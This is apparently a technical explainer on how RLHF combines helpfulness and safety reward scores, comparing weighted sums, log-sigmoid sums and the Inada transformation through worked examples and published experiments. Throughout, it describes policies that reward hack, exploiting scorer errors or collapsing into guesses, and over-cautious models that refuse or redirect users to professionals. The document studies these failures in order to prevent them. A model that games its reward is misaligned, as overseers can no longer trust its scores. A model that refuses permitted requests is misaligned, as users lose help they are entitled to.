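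What remains is to get $p(G=1\mid x,y)$ out of a reward model. If annotators had marked single responses as good or bad, and the model had learned to predict those marks, its score would be the logit of the probability and the reward would simply be $\ln\sigma(r)$. Comparisons between pairs contain no such marks. Wang and colleagues therefore call a response good if a judge would prefer it to the chosen reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model the probability of that is $\sigma(r-r^{\text{ref}})$, which gives

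$$u(x,y)=\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

This is the paper's first theorem. It holds if "good" means beating the reference, the Bradley-Terry model describes the judges correctly, and training reaches the optimum of the KL-penalised objective. Real training meets the last two conditions only approximately.

For the two excellent responses, which beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time, the raw scores multiplied the odds of the better one by ten at $\gamma=1$. The transformed scores multiply the odds by $0.999/0.99$, or about 1.01.

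### From one judgement to two

If a model should be both helpful and safe, the natural target is the starting model's responses that are both. By the same argument, the reward must then be the logarithm of the probability that a response is judged both helpful and safe.

Two separate reward models cannot supply that probability. One estimates how often judges find a response helpful enough, the other how often they find it safe enough, and neither contains any information about how often the two verdicts coincide. Wang and colleagues fill the gap with an assumption: once the prompt and the response are fixed, the two judgements are independent. The probabilities then multiply. Writing $h$ and $s$ for the centred scores,

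$$\ln p(\text{good on both}\mid x,y)=\ln\big(\sigma(h)\,\sigma(s)\big)=\ln\sigma(h)+\ln\sigma(s).$$

By the paper's second theorem, the optimal policy under this reward is the target policy for "good on both". The same holds for any number of objectives, with one term in the sum for each.

*UtilityMax Prompting* (2026), a framework for giving language models tasks with several objectives, treats a product of terms as a logical AND and a sum as a logical OR, because in a sum strength in one term can make up for weakness in another. Under this interpretation, summing log-sigmoid scores acts as an AND, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

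The effect disappears without the logarithm. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the sigmoid of the centred score, without a logarithm, as the reward for a single objective. If a developer added two such sigmoids, a response certain to win on helpfulness and certain to lose on safety would get $1+0=1$, the same total as a response exactly as good as both references, which would get $0.5+0.5=1$.

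Wang and colleagues compare two responses to show the difference from raw scores. Judges prefer the first to the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties. The second wins 45% of the time on one property and 99% on the other. Raw scores are logarithms of odds, so adding them amounts to multiplying the odds:

$$\frac{0.90}{0.10}\times\frac{0.90}{0.10}=81,\qquad \frac{0.45}{0.55}\times\frac{0.99}{0.01}=81.$$

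The raw sums are equal, so training on them leaves the ratio between the two responses unchanged. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.81 for the first response and about 0.45 for the second, so at $\gamma=1$ training on the log-sigmoid sum multiplies the ratio by 1.8 in favour of the first. The 99% adds so much to the raw sum because odds grow without limit as a probability approaches one, even though the probability itself can rise by at most another 0.01.

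### The filing cabinet again

The three responses to the filing-cabinet question tied under equal weights. Under the log-sigmoid rule they no longer do.

| Response | $\ln\sigma(h)$ | $\ln\sigma(s)$ | Reward | Chance of being good on both | Share after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer | −0.02 | −2.13 | −2.15 | 0.117 | 15% |
| Partial answer | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.63 | 0.534 | 70% |
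| Refusal | −2.13 | −0.02 | −2.15 | 0.117 | 15% |

The last column assumes $\gamma=1$ and a starting model that gives each response a third of the time. Training multiplies the odds of the partial answer against either of the others by about 4.6. Filtering gives the same result. Of 100 responses of each kind, a judge would keep about 12 full answers, 53 partial answers and 12 refusals, so partial answers would make up roughly 70% of those kept.

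With a weighted sum, the partial answer lost at every weight if it scored only +0.5 on both objectives. With summed log-sigmoid scores, it would keep the highest reward until its scores fell to about −0.65 on both, slightly worse than the reference on each. The rule ranks answers only by the probability that a judge would approve them on both objectives, and at −0.65 that probability is about 12%, the same as for the full answer. Some readers may still find this too generous to an evenly mediocre answer.

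The price of safety now depends on the response. The slope of $\ln\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$, so for a small change, one unit of safety is worth

$$\frac{\sigma(-s)}{\sigma(-h)}=\frac{1+e^{h}}{1+e^{s}}$$

units of helpfulness. For the partial answer this is 1. For the full answer, at $h=+4$ and $s=-2$, it is about 49. The figure applies at the margin, and a whole extra point of safety is worth about 71 times a whole extra point of helpfulness, because the helpfulness curve flattens further along the way. For the refusal the ratio is the other way round. Training thus pushes the full answer towards safety and the refusal towards usefulness, and the developer doesn't have to decide in advance which problem is more pressing.

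The safety score also limits how much helpfulness can raise the reward. Since $\sigma(h)$ never exceeds 1, the chance of being good on both counts never exceeds $\sigma(s)$. A response needs a safety score of at least +0.14 to match the partial answer's 0.534, however helpful it is. The response that scored +52 on helpfulness and −50 on safety now gets a reward of about −50.

The model that tosses a coin between the full answer and the refusal now also scores lower than one that always gives the partial answer, with an average reward of −2.15 against −0.63. The KL penalty is still $0.69\gamma$ lower for the coin toss, but this outweighs the difference in reward only if $\gamma$ is above about 2.2.

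It also becomes harder, though not impossible, to offset a loss on one prompt with gains on others. A gardening answer that goes from the reference's safety level to perfect safety adds at most 0.69 to the total. An answer about weapons that falls from the reference level to −4 subtracts 3.3, so it would take five such gardening answers to make up for it.

### Why each prompt needs its own zero

Preference data determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states this as a formal proposition. This constant causes no problem when the scores are simply added.

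The constant matters a great deal when scores are passed through a curve such as the log-sigmoid. Suppose two helpfulness models agree on every comparison, but one scores every answer to the filing-cabinet question 5 points higher than the other does. A developer who applied the log-sigmoid without first centring the scores could get very different results from the two models.

| Constant added to all helpfulness scores | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
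|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −5 | −3.44 | −4.33 | −7.02 |
| 0 | −2.15 | −0.63 | −2.15 |
| +5 | −2.13 | −0.32 | −0.07 |

Each row has a different winner. Shifting the helpfulness scores down five points puts all three on the steep part of the curve, so helpfulness dominates. If they are shifted up five points instead, they lie on the flat part, and the reward depends almost entirely on safety. The developer cannot determine from preference data which row is right.

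Centring a score by subtracting the score of a reference response removes the constant, since it appears in both. Without the log-sigmoid, the best policy would be the same for centred scores as for raw ones.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) met the same problem in *Helping or Herding?* when combining several reward models for one objective. They wanted to guard against the errors of any single model, for instance by taking the median or lowest score, but this is meaningless if each model has its own zero point for each prompt. They therefore added a penalty to the reward models' training, proportional to the square of $r(x,y_{\text{chosen}})+r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})$, which pushes the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

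That would also set the constant for the log-sigmoid rule, but zero would then mean roughly the middle of the pairs that annotators happened to compare. If both responses in a pair were very bad, the better one would still score above zero. A reference response lets the developer choose what zero means. Eisenstein and colleagues note that scorers trained on labels for single responses already have a fixed zero, and the cost model in *Safe RLHF* is partly trained on such labels.

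### When a response fails on both counts

The sum behaves least like "and" when both scores are low. When $z$ is well below zero, $\ln\sigma(z)$ is almost equal to $z$, so for a response far below both references, the rule is nearly a plain sum of the centred scores.

A response that scores −6 on safety and −1 on helpfulness has the same raw sum, −7, as one that scores −3.5 on each. Their log-sigmoid rewards are −7.32 and −7.06, so the balanced response has a small advantage, which would multiply its odds by 1.3 at $\gamma=1$. If the unbalanced response improved to 0 on helpfulness, its reward would rise to −6.70, above the balanced response's, although its safety score would still be 2.5 points lower. One extra point of helpfulness would then outweigh a serious safety failure, which the rule was meant to prevent.

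The derivation permits this because each of these responses has only about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being judged both helpful and safe. A rule based only on that chance barely distinguishes between them. But a developer may consider a harmful answer far worse than a useless one, and the probability of being "helpful and safe" doesn't reflect that difference.

How often this matters depends on where the references are set. Wang and colleagues advise using a reference response that is good, that the model could realistically produce, and that the scorer can still score meaningfully. If the references are too high, most responses fall on the straight part of the curve and the transformation changes little. If they are too low, rewards level off while the responses still need improvement. No general setting will work for every prompt, because the starting model has no decent answer to some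 of them. Training on those prompts begins with something close to a plain sum, so a high score on one reward can again make up for a low score on the other.

### Are the two judgements independent?

The independence assumption applies only to judgments of a fixed prompt and a fixed response, where only the judge and how they happen to decide can vary. Helpful responses can still be more or less safe, on average, than unhelpful ones.

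Conflict between the objectives is therefore no evidence against independence. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, some on one objective and some on both. Nearly half of the network units most active for helpfulness or harmlessness were shared between the two. Copying the activity of these units from a helpfulness-only model into a mixed one moved its scores in one direction, and copying it from a harmlessness-only model moved them in the other. This is a good reason to train two scorers. But it shows that the same features of a response often count for one objective and against the other, which can be true even if the two verdicts on each single response are independent.

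If two people drawn at random judge the response, one for helpfulness and one for safety, their verdicts are independent by construction. Independence is doubtful if "good on both" means that the same person would be satisfied with both. The probability of that can differ from the product $pq$, where $p$ and $q$ are the separate probabilities, but it is at most the smaller of the two and at least $p+q-1$ (or zero, if that is negative).

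The partial answer ranks first in the example whether or not the two objectives are independent. Its probability of being good is 0.731 on each objective, so its probability of being good on both can lie anywhere from 0.46 to 0.73, and the product, 0.53, is a guess within that wide range. For the full answer, with 0.982 for helpfulness and 0.119 for safety, the range is only 0.101 to 0.119, because nearly everyone approves of its helpfulness and the result depends almost entirely on safety. The partial answer is therefore between 3.9 and 7.2 times as likely as the full answer to be good on both.

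When two responses have similar products, their ranking can depend on the assumption that helpfulness and safety are independent. A response with 0.7 on both objectives has a product of 0.49, just ahead of one with 0.5 and 0.97, whose product is 0.485. Without that assumption, the probability of being both helpful and safe could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70 for the first response and from 0.47 to 0.50 for the second, so either could rank higher.

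Some judges are stricter than others, which is a likely source of correlation. Suppose half of them are lenient and approve the partial answer 95% of the time on each objective, while the strict half approve it 51.2% of the time. The average approval rate on each objective is still 0.731, but the chance that a randomly chosen judge approves on both is now $(0.95^2+0.512^2)/2=0.58$ instead of 0.53, even if each judge makes the two decisions independently. The product of the averages is therefore too low, mostly for responses in the middle of the range, on which strict and lenient judges disagree.

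AI judges can differ greatly in strictness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve language models grade student essays. On one exam, marked out of 1,000, the strictest and most lenient models were 219 points apart. When a model gave several sub-scores in a single call, they also reflected its overall impression of the essay. Asking for each sub-score in a separate call halved this effect.

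Grading essays on an absolute scale is quite different from comparing a response with a reference. In a comparison, a strict judge marks down the reference too, so part of the strictness should cancel. But a judge who generally likes one of the two responses could favour it on both helpfulness and safety, and that bias would not cancel. Wang and colleagues trained their scorers on Anthropic's comparisons, which can't be used to measure the strength of this bias because no conversation was judged on both qualities.

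In the extreme case, two scorers measure the same thing. The true chance of being good on both is then $p$, but the rule uses $p^2$ and so counts a single quality twice. *MIRO* (2025), which trains image generators on several reward scores, also starts from independent rewards, then discusses correlated ones, which it treats as common in practice. It estimates how many independent qualities a set of scores contains. For two scores with equal spread and correlation $\rho$, the estimate is $2/(1+\rho^2)$. The two GPT-4o-mini ratings that Chittepu and colleagues examined, with their correlation of 0.73, would count as about 1.3 separate qualities, and the dedicated scorers, at 0.13, as almost 2. These correlations are calculated across many responses, so they don't measure dependence between the verdicts on one response. But they suggest that a sum of two ratings from the same general-purpose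 judge may behave much less like "helpful and safe" than its formula implies.

The two scorers can also make errors on the same text even if the judges are independent. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built on the same pretrained network tend to share errors. They studied scorers for a single task, but Wang and colleagues also built both of their scorers on one network, T5-base. If both scorers overrate the same strange text, multiplying the two probabilities offers little protection.

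### Reference scores in place of weights

The log-sigmoid rule has no weights, but a developer may want to favour one objective. Multiplying one of the probabilities by a constant would not change how the responses rank, because it multiplies every response's product by the same amount. *UtilityMax Prompting* makes this point about products in general.

Weights on the logarithms do have an effect, because they become exponents:

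$$w_h\ln\sigma(h)+w_s\ln\sigma(s)=\ln\big(\sigma(h)^{w_h}\,\sigma(s)^{w_s}\big).$$

Such weights have an interpretation when they are whole numbers, although Wang and colleagues see no clear motivation or interpretation for them and leave them out. With $w_h=1$ and $w_s=2$, the expression is the log-probability that one judge finds the response helpful enough and two more, deciding independently, both find it safe enough. In the filing-cabinet example at $\gamma=1$, adding the second safety judge would raise the refusal's share from 15% to 22%, reduce the full answer's to about 3%, and give the partial answer 75%.

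Doubling both weights is the same as halving $\gamma$. When Wang and colleagues combined the two objectives in their runs, they used $\gamma$ values from about 0.014 to 0.11, far below the value of 1 in their worked examples. In theory, this corresponds to requiring approval from all of about 9 to 70 judges on each objective.

Systems outside chat training also use exponents of this kind. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks lists of items, combines its rewards in a weighted geometric mean, a product in which each factor is raised to the power of its weight. Its scores are rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the worst list in a group on any objective would score exactly zero on that objective, making its whole product zero. A small positive floor prevents this. The log-sigmoid rule needs no floor because the sigmoid of a finite score is never zero.

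Wang and colleagues set the balance with the reference scores instead. A lower reference for one objective means that more responses already exceed it, the curve flattens sooner, and training turns to the other objective. A higher reference has the opposite effect. The example shows how much depends on the choice:

| Safety reference | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
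| As before | 15% | 70% | 15% |
| 2 points higher | 6% | 62% | 33% |
| 4 points higher | 3% | 36% | 62% |

These are again the shares after training at $\gamma=1$. In the last row, the safety reference is as safe as the refusal. This is a natural standard for harmlessness, and Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference when they trained for harmlessness alone. When harmlessness is combined with helpfulness, a standard this demanding can make refusing the best policy. For the combined runs, they lowered the harmlessness reference to the median harmlessness of the starting model's responses. They set the helpfulness reference at the 75th percentile because a raw weighted sum had worked best with slightly more weight on helpfulness. They say that these choices are probably not optimal.

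Raising the safety reference has a more limited effect than putting an exponent on safety. It increases the reward for each extra point of safety, but only up to 1, the slope of the straight part of the curve. Compare a response at −6 on helpfulness and −1 on safety with one at −1 on helpfulness and −6 on safety. They tie with the original references, and raising the safety reference gives the safer response a lead of at most about 0.31. An exponent of 2 on safety gives it a lead of 4.7, so a developer who considers harm much worse than uselessness, even among bad answers, needs the exponent.

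## Summing log-sigmoid scores: the experiments

Wang and colleagues published their tests of the log-sigmoid sum in 2024, on models that were small for the time. Their data were the first batch of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They trained the reward models on half of each training set and used the other half for the alignment step. Each reward model was a fine-tuned T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, an instruction-tuned Google model, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred responses in the helpfulness data. This fine-tuned version is the starting model in all their comparisons.

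They trained the policy with PPO for 20,000 steps and repeated the training with a range of KL penalties. The log-sigmoid sum needs a weaker penalty than the raw sum to move the policy equally far, because its reward flattens once a response is good enough. They therefore compared policies that had diverged equally from the starting model, rather than policies trained with the same penalty.

The experiment that trained on both objectives used only prompts from the helpfulness data, because Bai and colleagues had needed a larger share of such prompts to avoid over-caution. This left out the red-teaming conversations, so the experiment is better evidence about ordinary requests than about dangerous ones.

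The baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, with a weight $w$ on helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.9. The comparison used the best-performing weight, which was 0.6 for reinforcement learning. The appendix lists KL penalties for the weighted sum only at weights of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, so the range of weights tested may have been narrower for reinforcement learning than for the less compute-intensive method described below.

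### How the team counted a win

A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median response to the same prompt on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The judge was a T5-XXL, a much larger model from the same family as the reward models. If the two scores were independent, the starting model would win 25% of the time. Its actual rate was probably lower, since responses that scored higher on one tended to score lower on the other.

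Training never optimised against the larger model, so it can expose responses that exploit quirks of the smaller ones. But the larger model learned from the same preference data. If Anthropic's crowdworkers overrated a certain style, both sizes of model could have learned to do the same, and the larger model would then score that style as an improvement.

The definition of a win also suits the log-sigmoid sum, which is derived from the probability of beating a reference on both objectives. A higher win rate therefore confirms that the rule works as derived, but not that users would prefer the resulting model. A response that narrowly misses the harmlessness median counts the same as a disastrous one, so the win rate is a poor measure of rare, severe failures.

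### Reference scores and single objectives

To set the reference score for each prompt, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting model, scored them, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then trained two further models to predict these two numbers from the prompt. Assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution, any percentile is

$$r^{\text{ref}}(x)=r^{\text{mean}}(x)+c\,r^{\text{std}}(x),$$

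where $c$ is 0 for the median and about 0.7 for the 75th percentile. If the predicted mean is 1.2 and the predicted standard deviation is 2, the 75th percentile is about 2.6. The assumption is doubtful for borderline requests, because a model that sometimes helps and sometimes refuses would produce two clusters of scores instead of a single peak.

The first experiments each used one objective. For helpfulness, the reference was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores. At every level of divergence, the transformed score gave a higher win rate than the raw one, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Using a second judge, a medium-sized PaLM 2 model, gave the same result. It compared each response with one from the starting model eight times in each order, and a majority vote decided the winner. This judge didn't depend on Anthropic's data in the way T5-XXL did, although it came from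 the same family as the policy.

Training with the transformed score also produced fewer very low and very high scores. The drop in very high scores suggests less reward hacking, in which the model exploits the scorer's errors.

The researchers looked for two shortcuts. Models trained on the raw helpfulness score tended to format their answers as lists, and those trained on the raw harmlessness score tended to tell users to consult a professional, much as Bai and colleagues' over-cautious models recommended therapy. To measure the second shortcut, the researchers identified the dominant topic in a heavily trained model's responses and counted the responses that contained words such as "therapist", "lawyer" or "police". Both shortcuts were substantially rarer in models trained on the transformed scores.

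An ablation on the helpfulness task tested centring and the log-sigmoid separately. Subtracting the reference without applying the log-sigmoid left performance unchanged, as the theory predicts. Applying the log-sigmoid without a reference, which set the threshold at zero for every prompt, made the model worse than training on the raw score. This supports the argument that each prompt needs its own threshold. The ablation did not cover the two-objective case.

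### Picking the best of k responses

In the two-objective experiments, the team first used the combined scores in best-of-$k$ sampling, which does not train the policy any further. The starting model writes $k$ responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest combined reward. The team tried values of $k$ up to 191.

The three answers to the filing-cabinet question show how the combining rule affects the result. Suppose the starting model gives each answer a third of the time, and an answer wins if it scores above zero on both objectives. Only the partial answer wins, and the log-sigmoid sum selects it whenever it is among the samples.

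| Rule | $k=1$ | $k=4$ | $k=16$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Log-sigmoid sum | 33% | 80% | 99.8% |
| Raw sum, $w=0.5$ (ties broken at random) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Raw sum, $w=0.6$ | 33% | 19% | 0.2% |

With a weight of 0.6, the raw sum selects the full answer whenever it is among the samples, so drawing more samples makes the result worse. Real responses vary much more than these three and don't lie exactly on a line, so the actual difference should be smaller.

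In the experiment, the best weight for the raw sum was 0.5, so the log-sigmoid sum used the starting model's median as the reference on both objectives. The log-sigmoid sum won more often than the raw sum. Wang and colleagues show this in curves but give no table of win rates, so it's hard to say how much more often.

Best-of-$k$ sampling helps to show where the gain comes from. It involves no gradient updates, so one rule cannot beat another by being easier to optimise. It also keeps the output close to the starting model. With $k=191$, no response can become more than 191 times as likely as before, and the divergence is at most $\ln k-(k-1)/k$, or about 4.3, whereas some of the reinforcement learning runs reached about 14. Staying this close limits reward hacking, so the team attributes most of the gain to the rule's preference for responses that are good on both objectives.

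The explanation is plausible, but scoring errors may also contribute. Even among 191 ordinary responses, one may have a mistakenly high score on one objective, and the raw sum is more likely than the log-sigmoid sum to select it.

### Training on both scores

For reinforcement learning, the team raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile and kept the harmlessness reference at the median. The log-sigmoid sum again won more often than the raw sum at the same divergence. At low divergence, it probably did so for the same reason as in best-of-$k$ sampling. At high divergence, the gap became much larger because the raw sum's win rate fell as training increased the divergence.

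The distributions of the two scores support the idea that the log-sigmoid sum favours responses that are good on both objectives. The team plotted helpfulness against harmlessness for best-of-$k$ samples selected from 191 responses, and for reinforcement learning policies with a divergence of about 14. A response's two scores were often similar under the log-sigmoid sum, whereas one was often much higher than the other under the raw sum. This held for both methods, although their plots looked quite different because best-of-$k$ selection can only choose among responses that the starting model already writes.

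These plots are more direct evidence than the win rates because they don't depend on the threshold for a win. A balanced distribution isn't necessarily better, since two mediocre scores are also balanced, but together with the higher win rates it makes the result convincing.

In the appendix, the team examined reward hacking by sorting responses by the small reward model's score and checking how the large one scored them. If the small model's score keeps rising while the large model's doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the small model's errors. With raw scores, the gap between the two models' scores was worse when training combined helpfulness and safety than when it used helpfulness alone.

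Their explanation is that the raw sum rewards extremely high harmlessness scores, even though harmlessness had the smaller weight. Responses with such scores tend to be less helpful, so to keep the helpfulness score up, the policy exploits errors in the helpfulness model more than it would if helpfulness were the only goal. Letting a high score on one objective offset a low score on the other can therefore also make the scores themselves less reliable. The log-sigmoid sum reduces this problem because extreme harmlessness scores and inflated helpfulness scores add almost nothing extra to the total.

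All the policies in the study came from one model, and the researchers chose the reference levels by hand. They did not report how much the results change with other reference levels. A developer without a tuned weighted sum as a guide might choose worse levels.

### A less favourable test on one objective

Fu and colleagues included the log-sigmoid rule in a comparison of ways to prevent reward hacking. They trained Google's 2-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B with PPO on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. They used only one reward model, so the experiment tests the shape of the curve but not how to combine objectives. The reference for the log-sigmoid was again the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores.

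| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model, adjusted for length | MT-Bench score (out of 10) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Log-sigmoid of centred score | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid of centred score | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged the responses on both benchmarks. The log-sigmoid avoided the collapse that came with the raw score, but on the first benchmark the model ended up slightly worse than before training. Its responses were 73% longer than the starting model's. During training, the reward kept rising while the win rate fell, which is the usual sign of reward hacking.

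This seems to conflict with the earlier results, but the KL penalty may explain much of the difference. Fu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005, about a quarter of the smallest that Wang and colleagues used when applying the log-sigmoid to helpfulness. With a penalty this weak, even the flat part of the curve can have a considerable effect. Raising a score from 5 to 6 points above the reference adds only 0.004 to the reward, but at the theoretical optimum this multiplies the response's odds by 2.3. In a separate experiment with the raw score, the Gemma team found that raising the penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate.

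The plain sigmoid did much better under the same conditions, which a weak penalty doesn't explain. The two curves have almost the same slope well above their reference levels. But the sigmoid's reference was the average response, roughly one standard deviation below the 85th percentile used for the log-sigmoid, so its reward flattened sooner. The curves also differ at low scores, where the sigmoid levels off and the log-sigmoid keeps falling. Fu and colleagues argue that rewards should have limits in both directions, because very large values make it harder for PPO's value network to learn what reward to expect. The comparison changed both the curve and the reference level, so it can't show which mattered more.

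Other parts of the study support the general approach. The reward model's predicted preference tracked the judge's verdicts up to a probability of about 0.8 and less closely above that, which is a good reason to stop rewarding very high scores. Centring mattered for the sigmoid too. A single reference response worked about as well as ten, so a developer may not need 64 samples and two extra models.

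With two objectives, though, adding plain sigmoids would again let a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. A geometric mean avoids this and is still bounded above and below. *C-MORAL* (2026), which trains language models to improve molecules on several properties at once, combines scores between 0 and 1 in this way. If those scores are sigmoids, the geometric mean for two objectives is $\sqrt{\sigma(h)\,\sigma(s)}$, which ranks responses exactly as the log-sigmoid sum does. The partial answer would get 0.73 and each of the others 0.34. The drawback is that the effect of improving either score is proportional to the geometric mean itself, so a response that fails badly provides little training signal.

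### When the scores are only yes or no

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, tested the log-sigmoid sum on newer models, but with objectives other than helpfulness and safety. They trained Qwen and Llama models to solve mathematics problems, giving one point for a correct answer and another for a second property. The second property was brevity in one set of runs and a negative final answer in the other. Rewarding negative answers was an artificial flaw in the grading, which conflicts with correctness on about 95% of the problems.

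Each score was either 0 or 1. The log-sigmoid version passed each score through $\ln\sigma\big(4(R-\tfrac12)\big)$, which gives −0.13 for a success and −2.13 for a failure. The total is −0.25 for two successes, −2.25 for one and −4.25 for none. These totals are equally spaced, as are the totals of 2, 1 and 0 from adding the raw scores.

The training algorithm was GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This removes any difference in offset or scale, so the log-sigmoid sum and the plain sum produce identical training signals. Their results differ by no more than the variation between runs.

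| Model and second reward | Accuracy before training | Trained on correctness only | Plain sum | Log-sigmoid sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-1.7B, brevity | 6.8% | 31.0% | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, brevity | 4.9% | 50.3% | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, negative answer | 6.8% | 31.0% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, negative answer | 4.8% | 50.3% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, negative answer | 49.9% | 76.7% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
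| Llama-3.1-8B, negative answer | 55.1% | 76.6% | 6.1% | 7.0% |

In the brevity runs, both sums led the Qwen models to stop reasoning and just guess. In the other runs, almost every answer was negative. The second reward was much easier to earn than the first, and neither sum made it depend on a correct answer.

Any curve applied separately to each yes-or-no score would have the same problem, because it only replaces two values with two others. A system that reduced both helpfulness and safety to pass or fail would therefore lose the protection described in the previous section. If helpfulness remained a graded score, the curve would still limit how much a high helpfulness score could offset a failed safety check.

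The derivation of the log-sigmoid sum requires a KL penalty, but these runs had none. Adding one probably wouldn't have helped. With the plain sum, a coefficient of 0.01 did not prevent the collapse in the Qwen models, and a coefficient of 1 kept them from learning much. Rewarding only responses that meet both objectives wasn't a reliable remedy either. In the brevity runs, it led to the same bare guesses, because a guess is occasionally right while a long correct solution gets no reward.

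### No repeat on newer chat models

Nobody appears to have repeated the two-objective experiment on a chat model from 2025 or 2026. Later work on Anthropic's data has mostly compared its methods with the weighted sum. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) tested a different curve on a Gemma model and compared it with the plain sum, not with the log-sigmoid sum. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) used reward models with 4 billion parameters and larger ones based on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as judges, and it varied the weight on helpfulness to trace the trade-off with harmlessness. Reward models of that size would allow a much stronger test of the log-sigmoid sum than the T5-base models used in 2024.

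## A curve from economics: the Inada reward transformation

The log-sigmoid rule comes from a probability argument, while Maura-Rivero and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, Google Research and the London School of Economics, took a curve of similar shape from economics. They object to adding raw scores for the familiar reasons that a high score can hide a very low one and that training keeps improving scores that are already good enough.

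In a 2026 workshop version of the paper, Maura-Rivero and colleagues illustrate this with a user who writes from a county jail and asks about common methods of escape. One response recommends destroying the building with the people in it. Another sympathises, mentions a broken window and begins to warn about the danger. Both are helpful enough, and each response's raw helpfulness and safety scores add up to the same total, although only the first response is dangerously harmful.

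### From bread to reward scores

In economics, "utility" is the satisfaction a person gets from something, such as bread. The Inada conditions, named after the economist Ken-Ichi Inada, describe how utility should depend on the amount a person has. More bread always brings more utility, but each extra loaf adds less than the one before. This added utility shrinks towards zero as the supply becomes unlimited, and it grows without limit as the supply runs out.

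A standard curve with these properties is the utility function with constant relative risk aversion:

$$U(C)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{C^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta} & \text{if } \eta\neq 1\\[2mm] \ln C & \text{if } \eta=1.\end{cases}$$

Here $C$ is the amount consumed and $\eta$ measures how strongly the person dislikes risk. (The paper uses $\gamma$ for this, but $\gamma$ already stands for the KL coefficient above.) At $\eta=0$ the curve is a straight line and the person is indifferent to risk. At $\eta=1$, doubling the number of loaves adds 0.69 to utility whether the person starts with one loaf or ten. Someone with ten loaves would refuse to bet five of them on a coin toss, because losing would lower utility by 0.69 and winning would raise it by only 0.41.

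Reward scores can be negative, and the logarithm of a negative number is undefined. Maura-Rivero and colleagues therefore use the curve only above a threshold $\tau$, the lowest score they consider satisfactory, and continue it below the threshold with a straight line:

$$\mathrm{IRT}(r)=\begin{cases}U(r-\tau+1) & \text{if } r>\tau\\ \beta\,(r-\tau) & \text{if } r\le\tau.\end{cases}$$

IRT stands for Inada reward transformation. The added 1 makes the two pieces meet at zero, since $U(1)=0$ for every $\eta$. Raising $\tau$ makes the threshold stricter, raising $\beta$ increases the penalty for falling below it, and raising $\eta$ makes the curve flatten sooner above it. The slope just above the threshold is always 1, so with $\beta=2$ a point of safety counts twice as much just below the threshold as just above it. With $\beta=1$ and $\eta=0$, the formula returns the raw score minus a constant.

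The transformation only partly satisfies the Inada conditions, because below the threshold its slope stays at $\beta$ however bad the response is, instead of growing without limit. This probably helps training, because enormous penalties for a few terrible responses could otherwise dominate the updates.

### Transforming one score or both

A developer can apply the curve to one score and add the other unchanged, which Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the partial form, or apply it to both, which they call the full form. The table uses the settings they eventually chose, $\beta=2$, $\eta=1$ and $\tau=0$. The shares again assume a KL coefficient of 1 and a starting model that gives each response a third of the time.

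| Response | Reward, safety transformed | Share after training | Reward, both transformed | Share after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full answer | 0.00 | 14% | −2.39 | 2% |
| Partial answer | 1.69 | 76% | 1.39 | 96% |
| Refusal | −0.39 | 10% | −2.39 | 2% |

The partial answer ranks first both times. But when only safety is transformed, the full lock-picking answer ranks above the refusal. Its safety score of −2 becomes a penalty of 4, which cancels its helpfulness score of +4. The refusal's safety score of +4 shrinks to 1.61, while its low helpfulness score stays the same. To reverse that order, a developer would have to raise $\beta$ above about 2.2.

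If helpfulness is left untransformed, two points of helpfulness still offset each point of safety lost below the threshold. A full answer that scored +6 on helpfulness instead of +4 would therefore overtake the partial answer. Transforming both scores would raise the helpfulness score the full answer needs to about 217. Under the log-sigmoid sum, no helpfulness score would be high enough.

### How the curve differs from the log-sigmoid

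Both curves are concave when $\beta$ is at least 1, and both are nearly straight at low scores. They differ more at high scores, as their slopes show.

| Score relative to threshold or reference | Slope of log-sigmoid | Slope of Inada curve ($\beta=2$, $\eta=1$) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −4 | 0.98 | 2 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 2 |
| +1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| +4 | 0.018 | 0.20 |
| +9 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |

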